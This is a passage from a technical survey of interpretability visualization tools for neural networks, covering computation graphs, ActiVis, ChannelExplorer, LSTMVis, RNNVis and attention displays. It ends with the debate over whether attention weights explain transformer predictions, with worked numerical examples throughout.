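Grouping operations by name can create loops that the model does not have. Suppose operation A sends data to C, and D sends data to B, which forms no loop. If a tool groups A and B into one box and C and D into another, the closed boxes appear to send data back and forth. Pan and colleagues remove such false loops by splitting one of the boxes, in this case into one for C and one for D. This works for almost all the loops at the top level of a graph, but repeating it at lower levels would increase the number of boxes exponentially.

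Besides colouring repeated structures, Pan and colleagues' tool stacks identical parts into a pile labelled with the number of copies. With two levels of BERT open, TensorBoard, which contains the TensorFlow visualizer, draws more than 4,000 nodes and edges, while their tool draws fewer than 100.

To find out whether this helps, Pan and colleagues gave each of 24 engineers and graduate students one of the two tools and four tasks. Two of the tasks were to work out how many layers an unnamed network had (34) and to check whether a piece of code matched the graph. Users of the new tool were significantly more accurate on both. They were also significantly faster at recognizing which family a network belonged to, but the other five comparisons of accuracy and time showed no significant difference. These results are weaker than they look, because all the graphs came from MindSpore, the framework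 the new tool was designed for, and because Pan and colleagues used a statistical test for paired measurements although no participant had tried both tools. Still, questions about a network's wiring have known answers, so they could mark responses as right or wrong.

Wiring also matters in practice. In a scenario Pan and colleagues describe, a developer finds that the second convolution in a small network takes 169 microseconds, longer than any other operation. He locates it in the graph and sees that it uses 32-bit numbers, while the first convolution uses 16-bit ones. After he switches it to 16 bits and retrains the network, the convolution takes 110 microseconds. Google still develops tools for this kind of work. *Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) lists performance bottlenecks and model conversion faults among the problems a graph can help engineers solve. Google's announcement of the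 tool for developers reports that it smoothly displays tens of thousands of nodes.

### ActiVis and the graph as a way in

None of these graphs shows what the network does with a particular input. ActiVis (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) uses the computation graph mainly as a menu, where the user clicks on a point in the model to see the activations there.

Kahng and colleagues started the project in April 2016. They designed it with more than 15 researchers, engineers and data scientists at Facebook, who worked with text and tables of numbers as well as images, in datasets that could have billions of rows. Some of these staff studied a model through single examples they knew well. Others, whose inputs consisted of thousands of hard-to-read numbers, preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics.

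An early version of ActiVis drew a block of activations for every operation, which became overwhelming for models with close to a hundred operations. The engineers usually cared about only a few points in the model, so Kahng and colleagues separated the graph from the activations. They also gave the result of each operation its own node. In the TensorFlow visualizer, WX + B has five nodes: W, X, B, the multiplication and the addition. ActiVis adds one for the product WX and one for the final sum. This makes the graph bigger, but users can click on a node to see the result of an operation.

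A developer connects a model to ActiVis by adding three function calls, *preprocess*, *process* and *postprocess*, to the model's code. The first takes a list of the data nodes whose activations ActiVis should record, since recording all of them would take too much time and storage. After training, colleagues can open ActiVis from a link in Facebook's machine learning platform without writing any code.

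In ActiVis, clicking a node opens its activation matrix, which shows rows for single inputs next to averaged rows for subsets of inputs. ActiVis creates a subset for each class, and users can define others by a phrase in the text, a condition such as "age > 20", or the model's prediction. For images, a developer could use an object detector to form a subset of pictures that contain dogs. Users can also sort the neurons by their activation for one class, which makes it easier to spot inputs that follow that class's pattern.

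A t-SNE projection next to the matrix shows each input as a dot. Kahng and colleagues added it after a researcher asked for more than averages. They first tried showing the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations, but other researchers warned that statistics for single neurons could miss patterns across many neurons. When the user points at a subset's row, the projection highlights the subset's members, showing whether they are close together or spread out.

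### Questions that begin with "What is"

Kahng and colleagues explain the system through an invented user, Susan, who has trained a convolutional network to sort questions into six categories, such as descriptions, locations and numbers. The data come from a public collection of 5,500 questions.

Susan opens the last hidden layer. The six classes have clearly different rows in the matrix, which is encouraging, but they overlap in the projection. This can happen because averages may differ even when many individual inputs lie near the boundary. She turns to a third panel, which shows each input as a small square, with correct classifications on the left and errors on the right. Many questions about numbers are on the right, and their border colours show that the model classified them as requests for a description. These questions often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a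 golf ball?"

She adds two correctly classified number questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix, and their activations are very different. Then she makes a subset of all questions that begin with "What is". Its row has no visible pattern, so she infers that the model may not have learned to distinguish between different kinds of "What is" questions. She decides to train more models, for instance with longer sequences of words as input features.

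The errors make Susan's suspicion reasonable, but the last row adds little to it, because even a perfect model can produce a row with no pattern. If such a model gave every description question the activations (1, 0) and every number question (0, 1), a subset with equal numbers of both would average (0.5, 0.5). Susan could have split the subset by true category and compared the two rows. If "What is" questions about numbers had nearly the same activations as "What is" questions about descriptions, the model would be failing to separate them at that layer. ActiVis allows such subsets, but the example stops before any such test and before the new models are trained.

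### How ActiVis computes a subset

The computation behind these rows is short. Take four questions:

1. What is a golf ball?
2. What is the diameter of a golf ball?
3. How many dimples does a golf ball have?
4. How many holes does a golf course have?

The first subset contains the questions that begin with "What is", and the second contains those with numeric answers. Question 2 belongs to both. The membership matrix S has a row for each question and a column for each subset, with 1 for a member and 0 otherwise. The activation matrix A has a row for each question and a column for each of three neurons. The activations are made up.

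| Question | S: "What is" | S: number | A: neuron 1 | A: neuron 2 | A: neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Transposing S turns its columns into rows, so that Sᵀ has one row per subset:

Sᵀ = [1 1 0 0; 0 1 1 1]

Multiplying Sᵀ by A adds up the activations of each subset's members:

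SᵀA = [1.4 0.2 0.3; 0.6 0.6 1.8]

The "What is" subset, for example, gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for neuron 1. ActiVis then normalizes, which here means dividing each row by the number of questions in the subset, two for the first and three for the second:

averages = [0.7 0.1 0.15; 0.2 0.2 0.6]

The user sees these two rows. Question 2 has the activations (0.6, 0.0, 0.3), which are much closer to the "What is" average than to the number average, as one might expect for a question the model mislabels.

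Each question needs 2 × 3 = 6 multiplications, one for each pair of subset and neuron, so four questions need 24 and eight need 48. In general, N inputs, k subsets and n neurons need N · k · n multiplications, which grows linearly with the number of inputs when k and n are fixed. Comparing every pair of inputs would scale much worse, with 6 pairs for four questions and 28 for eight. Kahng and colleagues report that the computation takes about as long as testing the model, and they tried it on a dataset with 5 million training examples.

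Filling in S can be the slower part, because for each new subset ActiVis has to load the dataset into memory and check which inputs meet the condition. Kahng and colleagues did not make this step run in real time because users often knew beforehand which subsets they wanted. That choice is reasonable for routine checks but suits someone like Susan less well, since she thought of her subset only after reading the errors.

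### Three sessions at Facebook

For the case studies, Kahng and colleagues recruited three Facebook employees, whom they called Bob, Dave and Carol. Each had a 60-minute session, which included an interview and an introduction to ActiVis, and then explored their own text classifiers while thinking aloud.

Bob and Dave were building models to detect a person's intent, such as finding transport when the person writes "I need a ride". Both kept sentences whose correct label they knew, and they liked being able to compare these with the rest of a class. Bob started from the graph. He knew that his model relied on convolution but was curious about the details, and he found where it used padding, the filler values added at the edges of an input. He then opened the convolution's output and saw that some words produced strong activations, while others that he had expected to matter did not.

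Carol, a data scientist, noticed that some texts with very different content had similar activations, and that some neurons were not active at all. She decided to change the training settings.

The sessions show that people could learn the tool quickly and use it on their own models. The CNNVis case studies could not show this because they involved a long collaboration. The sessions provide much less evidence about whether the findings were right. Kahng and colleagues do not report whether Carol's new settings improved her model, and inactive neurons alone do not prove that a model has a fault. They also describe a research scientist called Alice who cuts the number of neurons and gets better results, but they wrote this scenario from discussions with several teams, so it is not a measured improvement.

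### Wiring, activity and learned content

The three graphs answer different questions about the same network.

| Question | TensorFlow Graph Visualizer | ActiVis | CNNVis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operation feeds which? | Yes, in detail | Yes | Only roughly, by layer |
| Which neurons respond to this input? | No | Yes | No, only class averages |
| What does a neuron detect? | No | Only by comparing inputs or subsets | Partly, from image patches |
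| How strong are the connections between groups of neurons? | No | No | Yes, as average weights |

A developer who suspects that a layer is missing can check the wiring directly, whereas the activations might look normal. The wiring doesn't help explain why the model mistook the pizza for a bell pepper, because the same operations run for every photograph. ActiVis could show which neurons respond to the pizza as they do to bell peppers. To find out what these neurons detect, the user would have to guess, define a subset such as "pictures with a red dot", and see whether its row stands out. Users can only test the guesses that occur to them. One of the Facebook engineers suggested that ActiVis should propose interesting subsets itself. Even if a row stands out, it only shows that a neuron responds to the red dot, not that this response changes the model's answer.

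### Starting from the data

ChannelExplorer, by Zaman and colleagues, prioritizes activation data over architecture. It still draws a graph of layers, but the user starts by choosing classes of images and looking for those that the network confuses. The layer nodes contain displays of activations, and the user can open several to compare them side by side.

ChannelExplorer's basic unit is the channel, the map of activations that one kernel produces. It reduces each map to a single number, a step that Liu and colleagues left unexplained for CNNVis. By default, it takes the absolute value of each activation, discards values below a threshold and adds up the rest. Strong positive and negative activations therefore do not cancel out, but the user cannot tell them apart.

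To compare two images at a given layer, the program selects the most active channels for each and computes their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = channels in both selections / channels in either selection

If the selections are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. Flattening does not distort this number as it does distances in a projection, but the number does depend on how many channels the program selects.

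Zaman and colleagues ran 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, through the image classifier InceptionV3 and saw a small separate cluster in its later layers. The images in that cluster showed tigers, so they were probably mislabelled. A computation graph could not have revealed this error, because it was in the data.

ChannelExplorer ranks channels by how well they separate the chosen classes. When Zaman and colleagues removed up to 74 per cent of the channels in one late layer, accuracy fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. The layer therefore had many channels it didn't need, but the test doesn't show that a person needs to look at the display, because the ranking is automatic and two standard automatic methods, which removed 40 per cent of a layer's weights, scored 0.501. In a user study, all nine graduate students picked unhelpful channels from the bottom half of the display,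 and removing these did no harm either, but the program had already put its lowest-ranked channels there.

Zaman and colleagues describe ActiVis as a table of average activations per class, but it also has rows for single inputs. ActiVis and ChannelExplorer differ mainly in scale. ActiVis can condense millions of inputs into one row, which hides how they differ. ChannelExplorer keeps each image visible, but its matrices become hard to read beyond about 50 images. It also works best on image-based layers and does not suit transformers. ActiVis accepts text, but not at points in a model where the number of neurons depends on the input, such as the number of words in a document.

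## How do tools show what a recurrent network remembers?

Texts differ in length, and a recurrent neural network (RNN) copes with this by reading one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a vector that it carries on to the next word. In a simple RNN of the kind that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, the update is

hₜ = tanh(U · hₜ₋₁ + W · xₜ)

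Here xₜ is the vector for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word, and U and W are learned weights. The tanh function keeps every result between −1 and 1.

CNNVis cannot draw this feedback loop. Unrolling the loop over a 30-word review gives a chain of 30 copies of the hidden layer. All the copies have the same weights, so a diagram of the weights would repeat one picture 30 times. The hidden state differs from copy to copy, so a tool has to show how this vector changes over the course of the text.

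For example, a network might have a single unit (a neuron in the hidden state), with U equal to 1. If the word "great" adds 1 to the sum and the next two words, "food" and "here", add 0, the unit's value is tanh(1) = 0.76 after "great", tanh(0.76) = 0.64 after "food" and 0.57 after "here". The effect of "great" is still present after two more words, but it shrinks with each one.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) reduce this fading with a second vector, the cell state:

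cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step, and g is new content. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its old value. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with similar gates.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) examined what LSTMs remembered while predicting the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. Another tracked the length of the line. The paper showed static pictures of selected cells, so readers could not inspect the others.

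### Selecting a phrase in LSTMVis

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for exploring what a recurrent network remembers. They first tried a heatmap with words along one axis and units along the other, but it scaled badly and drew attention to neighbouring units, even though the order of units is arbitrary. They replaced it with a parallel coordinates plot, in which each word has a vertical axis and each unit is a line connecting its values across the words. In an early version, users had to mark a range of values on one axis after another, which was cumbersome. In the finished tool, they select words in the text and set one threshold, ℓ.

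One analysis in LSTMVis starts from the phrase "a little prince". With the threshold ℓ set to 0.3, the tool selects every unit whose value is at least 0.3 on all three words. Raising ℓ to 0.6 leaves fewer units. Some of these may have been on for a long time and be unrelated to the phrase, so the user also requires the units to be off at the word before it, "of", and then at the full stop after it. The remaining units turn on with the phrase and off when it ends.

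The user may now guess that these units respond to short descriptions of a person. To test the guess, LSTMVis searches the whole dataset for other passages where the same units are on. It ranks passages by how many of the selected units are on throughout, and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional units on. Suppose the user's selection is units {2, 5, 9, 14}:

| Passage | Units that are on | Selected units among them | Additional units | Rank |
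|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9, 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 31 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2, 5, 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The datasets often have more than a million words, so the program scores only passages in which some minimum number of the selected units are on. It lists the top 50 and can colour each word by an annotation such as its part of speech. If the list is full of phrases about princes and old kings, it supports the guess. If it contains all kinds of noun phrases, the user has to widen the guess, and if it has no pattern, the user has to drop the guess.

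The ranking would place a passage in which all four selected units and a hundred others are on before passage C, even though passage C's overall hidden state may be much closer to that of the original phrase. The threshold also discards information, since units at −0.9 and zero both count as off.

### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tested the tool on data whose structure they knew. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on an artificial language of nested brackets, up to four levels deep, in which every digit gives the current level. They selected "(4", the start of a fourth level, and found that several units were on for exactly such stretches. The passages that matched this selection were fourth-level passages of various lengths. They could check each match because the rules of the language fix the level at every position.

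The next example uses English, which has no such rules to check against. The model is an LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. The researchers chose units that were on during "a very marked" and off at "improvement", the noun that completes the phrase. All the matches they show are noun phrases, and most begin with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases instead.

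Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, so they tested the hypothesis separately. For every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data, they recorded which units were on, then mapped these patterns with principal component analysis. The two kinds of phrase fell into different regions of the map. This is better evidence than 50 matches, because it covers phrases nobody had picked by hand. But it doesn't show that the network represents phrases as such, because noun phrases and verb phrases contain different kinds of words, and a hidden state that reflected only the last word or two might also separate them.

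The third network, trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, learned to predict the next chord. Its single units were easy to interpret. One turned on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved, even for progressions of different lengths. In text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found units this easy to interpret, except for quotes, brackets and commas. They selected the chord examples as prototypes and don't report how often a unit failed to turn on for its progression or turned on without it.

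People outside the project could also use the tool. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) applied the same steps to a network that predicts the next event in a business process. They found units that responded to particular events and one that responded to a sequence of three events. A genomics researcher who worked with Strobelt and colleagues noticed that one layer of his model used very few of its units, which helped him plan his next experiments.

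### Expected responses in RNNVis

A user of LSTMVis needs a phrase to start from. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents RNNVis, which instead starts with a summary of all the units and the words that change their activations.

Since the hidden state starts at zero, its final value is the sum of all the changes along the way. Ming and colleagues treat each change, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the network's response to word t. The response depends on what came before, so they average it over all N occurrences of a word w:

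expected response to w = (1/N) · Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

RNNVis describes each unit in a recurrent network by the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. A unit's expected response to a word is the average change in the unit when that word occurs. If "bad" occurs three times and changes a unit by −0.6, −0.4 and −0.5, the unit's expected response to "bad" is −0.5. For LSTMs, RNNVis uses changes in the cell state.

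A change in the hidden state isn't always caused by the current word. In the one-unit network above, "food" contributes nothing, yet the unit falls from 0.76 to 0.64 because the effect of "great" is fading. RNNVis would count this change of −0.12 as a response to "food". Averaging over occurrences of "food" removes most of this error if the unit is positive before the word about as often as it is negative, but not if nearly all the reviews are favourable.

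The expected responses form a grid with a row for each word and a column for each unit. RNNVis groups both at once, which is called co-clustering. With invented numbers:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| he | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| for | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| she | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The large values connect "with" and "for" to units 1 and 3, and "he" and "she" to units 2 and 4. RNNVis draws each group of units as a "memory chip", a rectangle of small squares, and each group of words as a word cloud. A link between a chip and a cloud shows the average response, here 0.55 for the prepositions and units 1 and 3. Clicking a word colours every square by its response to that word. The user can also enter a sentence. RNNVis then draws a small bar chart for each word, showing how much each chip holds and how much has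 just changed.

RNNVis averages positive and negative weights together when it computes its links. In one LSTM, Ming and colleagues found two units that both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If two such units were in the same chip, their responses would cancel and the link could disappear. CNNVis avoided this problem by averaging positive and negative weights separately.

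### Five language models and a sentiment classifier

Ming and colleagues designed RNNVis with two experts, who were also co-authors and each took part in one case study. The first case study compared five two-layer networks that predict the next word. Perplexity measures how unsure such a network is about that word, and a perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely words.

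| Network | Units per layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 200 | 115.7 |
| Medium LSTM | 600 | 93.5 |
| Large LSTM | 1,500 | 88.0 |
| Simple RNN | 600 | 119.9 |
| GRU | 600 | 116.4 |

Even in the small LSTM, prepositions such as "with" and "for" formed one cloud and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" formed another, although nobody had trained it on grammar. The expert then compared the simple RNN with the medium LSTM and saw that the RNN's hidden state changed much more at each word. He suggested that the LSTM's "lazy" updates might explain its longer memory. This is plausible, but the display compared the RNN's hidden state with the LSTM's cell state, which are different quantities.

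He also found that the GRU's responses looked more like the LSTM's, and Ming and colleagues suggest this may be why GRUs and LSTMs perform alike. But the two perform differently in their own table, where the GRU is 3.5 points from the simple RNN and 22.9 points from the LSTM of the same size.

For the second case, Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify 20,000 Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It classified 88.6 per cent of the test reviews correctly. The expert requested two clusters, which produced one word cloud with words like "never" and "not" and another with words like "love" and "awesome". He then entered "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", followed by the same sentence with its halves swapped. The word "though" caused a larger negative response when it followed the praise. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to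 use context. Part of the response could also come from the effect of the praise fading, as with "food" in the one-unit network.

The negative word cloud lacked obvious words such as "bad" and "worst", which do occur in the reviews. This made the expert suspect that the network handled negative reviews less well, and a look at the code showed that the data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. Counting the labels would also have revealed this quickly. After the team balanced the data by oversampling, a retrained network reached 91.91 per cent accuracy on the test set, and the missing words appeared in the cloud. Ming and colleagues do not say whether they also balanced the test set. If they did, the accuracies before and after would be hard to compare.

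Four other specialists then explored both classifiers, and all four correctly guessed which was more accurate. This would happen by chance one time in 16. One of them at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network.

### Starting from a guess or from an overview

RNNVis follows Shneiderman's rule of showing an overview first. Strobelt and colleagues tried this for LSTMVis but abandoned it because projections and summary statistics revealed few patterns in large datasets. Ming and colleagues argue that the line plot in LSTMVis does not scale to hundreds or thousands of units, and Strobelt and colleagues also report difficulties above 500 units.

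LSTMVis and RNNVis each miss things that the other would show. LSTMVis would not have drawn attention to the absence of "worst", since a user has to think of a word before selecting it. A user of RNNVis could miss Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell. In a text with straight quotation marks, the same character turns the cell on and then off, say by +0.9 and −0.9, so the cell's expected response to that character is zero. RNNVis's detailed view would show both responses, but only to a user who already had a reason to open it. In LSTMVis, selecting any quotation would probably bring the cell up.

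Both tools have trouble when a network spreads one piece of information over many units. Suppose the network stores a quantity as the sum of two units. The states (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) then all represent 1.0. With a threshold of 0.6, LSTMVis would count only the first unit as on in the first state, neither in the second, and only the second unit in the third, so it would not match any of the three with another. RNNVis would miss a word that raises a hundred units by 0.01 each, because each response is tiny.

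Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied a GRU with only 15 units that solved sums such as 5 − (2 − 3). Plots of single units gave hints but no firm conclusions, so they trained a simple linear model, called a diagnostic classifier, to read a chosen quantity from all the units together. They tested whether the network works out the inner bracket first, in which case it would hold −1 after reading the 3, or keeps a running total, which would be 6. On sums with nine numbers, the classifier's readings had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket results. Like LSTMVis, a diagnostic classifier requires a hypothesis, but it also measures how well the hypothesis fits. A good fit shows that the information is present, but not that the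 network uses it.

Sentiment classifiers are a simple case of information spread across many units. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied LSTMs, GRUs and other recurrent networks on Yelp and film reviews. Plots of single units looked inscrutable, but in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions in the space of all units accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. Positive words pushed the hidden state one way along a line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. The state mostly served as a running tally of positive and negative words, and the tally lasted for about 1,000 words, far longer than the average review. RNNVis had shown signs of this, since "worst" and "excellent" moved the units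 of the balanced classifier in nearly opposite directions, but its display divided what may have been one quantity into two clusters.

Information can also be concentrated in a single unit. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes an LSTM in which one unit classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. That unit is easy to read once found, but RNNVis was built for at most about 2,000 units, and LSTMVis would have had to draw a line for each of the 4,096.

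### After recurrent networks

LSTMVis and RNNVis were made for the leading language models of 2016 and 2017. When transformers replaced those models, researchers adapted the search for similar states. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) compares a token's whole vector with those in a reference text and again shows the 50 best matches. *VisBERT* (van Aken and Löser, 2020) follows the vectors from layer to layer instead of from word to word. Comparing whole vectors requires no threshold, but it no longer shows which units made two passages alike.

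Recurrent states have since returned in Mamba models and in hybrids that combine Mamba layers with attention, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) translates these states into words with a "lens", a map computed from the average effect of changes in the state on the model's later layers. Wang and Reid tested whether the lens could recover concepts that a model needs on the way to an answer, such as Seattle when the model is asked which U.S. state the Space Needle is in. In Mamba-2, reading the recurrent state worked better on all six kinds of task than reading the vector that passes from layer to layer, although it recovered little in poetry. Changing the answer was harder, because when Wang and Reid replaced a concept in tasks that need two steps of reasoning, the models often returned the new concept itself instead of the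 answer that should have followed from it.

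## Does a picture of attention explain a transformer's output?

A transformer takes in all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) at once and updates its representation of each one layer by layer, drawing directly on the others. It therefore does not need a hidden state to carry information from word to word. Attention weights measure how strongly each update draws on each token. They are easy to show as lines between words, and a thick line looks like a reason for the model's output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain that output.

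### One row of attention weights

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the keys k₁ to kₙ of all n tokens:

attention weights = softmax(q · k₁/√d, q · k₂/√d, …, q · kₙ/√d)

The dot product q · k multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries in each. Suppose a head with d = 4 is updating "barked" in "The dog barked", and the query for "barked" is (1, 2, 0, 1). With invented keys, the row of weights comes out as follows:

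| Token | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| barked | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

A display of this head would show a thick line from "barked" to "dog", a thinner one from "barked" to itself, and a faint one from "barked" to "The". The other two words have their own rows.

The head then uses the weights to average the values, and the result is its output for "barked". The lines don't show the values. If the values were single numbers, say 10 for "The", 0.1 for "dog" and 1 for "barked", the three tokens would contribute 0.90, 0.07 and 0.24. "The" would contribute the most despite having the faintest line.

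The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 such grids of weights for every text. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds them to the token's old vector and passes the result through a small network of ordinary neurons. As a result, the vector at "dog" also contains information from the words around it from the second layer on.

### Lines for one sentence

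*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which shows users which tokens each attention head connects. One view draws lines between tokens for chosen heads in a layer, and another shows all the heads as thumbnails. A third breaks an attention weight down into the entries of the query and key vectors that produced it.

Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model continued as if "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. In the display of one attention head, "She" had a strong line to "nurse", while "He" had a stronger line to "doctor". Vig suggests such a display could help people find and control the source of a bias. The generated text had already revealed the bias, so the display added only a possible location for its source. But Vig did not switch the head off to see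 whether the continuations changed.

exBERT joins this kind of display to its search for tokens with similar vectors, because Hoover and colleagues think that people can misread attention if they don't know what the vectors contain. They blanked out "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for matches to the blank. In an early layer the best matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and from layer 6 the matches suggested that BERT was treating the blank as a verb.

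The user can also search by the output of the heads. At layer 5, with all the heads included, 18 of the 50 best matches were words that attended most strongly to their direct object ("din" is the direct object of "escape", for example). No single head had this pattern, so a user who checked the heads one at a time would have missed it. Two heads together reproduced it, though they sometimes picked out words like "the" instead.

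### Two models, or many sentences

Developers often fine-tune a ready-made model such as BERT, which means training it further for one task. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a tool for examining how this changes the model's attention. The tool places a special token, whose final vector BERT uses to classify the text, at the centre of a set of rings. The first ring contains the tokens that the special token attends to with a weight above a threshold, the next ring contains the tokens that those attend to, and so on back to the first layer. Colours show whether a connection occurs in the original model, the fine-tuned one or both.

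In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For a pair with different meanings, DeRose and colleagues selected "looking to" in the second sentence. The fine-tuned model connected it to "solid chance to", the phrase that made the first sentence different, while the original model connected it only to nearby words. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to compare the right phrases. However, the tool shows one pair at a time, and they acknowledge that it has no good way to summarize many pairs. A chain of lines across several layers also shows only that information could have travelled along it.

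*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows tokens from many sentences on one map. Each token has two dots, one projected from its query vector and one from its key vector, and a sample of 200 sentences gives about 10,000 dots per attention head. A query should lie close to the keys it gives high weights, but the raw query vectors are often far from the raw key vectors.

Yeh and colleagues fix this with two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They add the same vector to every key, which adds the same amount to every score in a row. In the example above, scores of 0, 2 and 1 might become 5, 7 and 6, and the softmax would still return 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. They also multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by it, so c cancels out of each dot product. After this, distance had an average correlation of −0.938 with the dot product in BERT and −0.792 in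 GPT-2. Flattening the vectors into a map adds further distortion, and one expert they interviewed asked how he could know whether to trust what he saw.

For some heads in BERT's third layer, the dots formed spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured the dots by position in the sentence, looked at single sentences, and found that each token in these heads attended mostly to the next one. The spirals made these heads quick to find among the 144, and the lines between tokens confirmed the pattern.

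In many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, most of the attention went to the first token, whatever it was. Vig calls this "null attention". The attention weights from each token must add up to 1, so a head has to assign them somewhere even when no token is relevant. The thickest line in the display may therefore come from a head that contributes little.

### Different weights, same prediction

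In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mainly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states, and the network made its prediction from that average.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. The gradient and deletion measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention. If attention identified the important words,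 one would expect it to agree more closely with both measures, although Jain and Wallace do not treat either as the truth.

In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This suggests that τ was lower in the recurrent network because the hidden state at one word also contains information from other words, so a weight on the state is not a weight on the word alone.

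The second test changed the weights. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In many cases, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum of about 0.69 on the scale they used, which starts at 0.

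Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three hidden states would contribute −4, −2 and 0 to the score at full weight. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) give −2, and so do weights of (0, 1, 0). A classifier with two classes reduces a whole review to one such score, so many sets of weights can give the same result.

One exception was a network that detected diabetes from hospital records. When it predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these records are such strong evidence that the network needs to pick them out.

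### What counts as an alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A real network computes these weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a single network would produce the alternative weights across a whole dataset.

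Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they gave every word the same weight, the F1 score (which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. If a network does as well without learned weights, it is no surprise that changing them has little effect. They therefore dropped both news tasks.

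Next they trained a single rival network for each remaining task. Its training rewarded it for matching the original's predictions and for having different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ from the original's. For film reviews, one rival network reached a difference of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. For diabetes, a rival with a difference of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. But their result for film reviews largely supports Jain and Wallace's claim, since the alternative weights now came from a working network.

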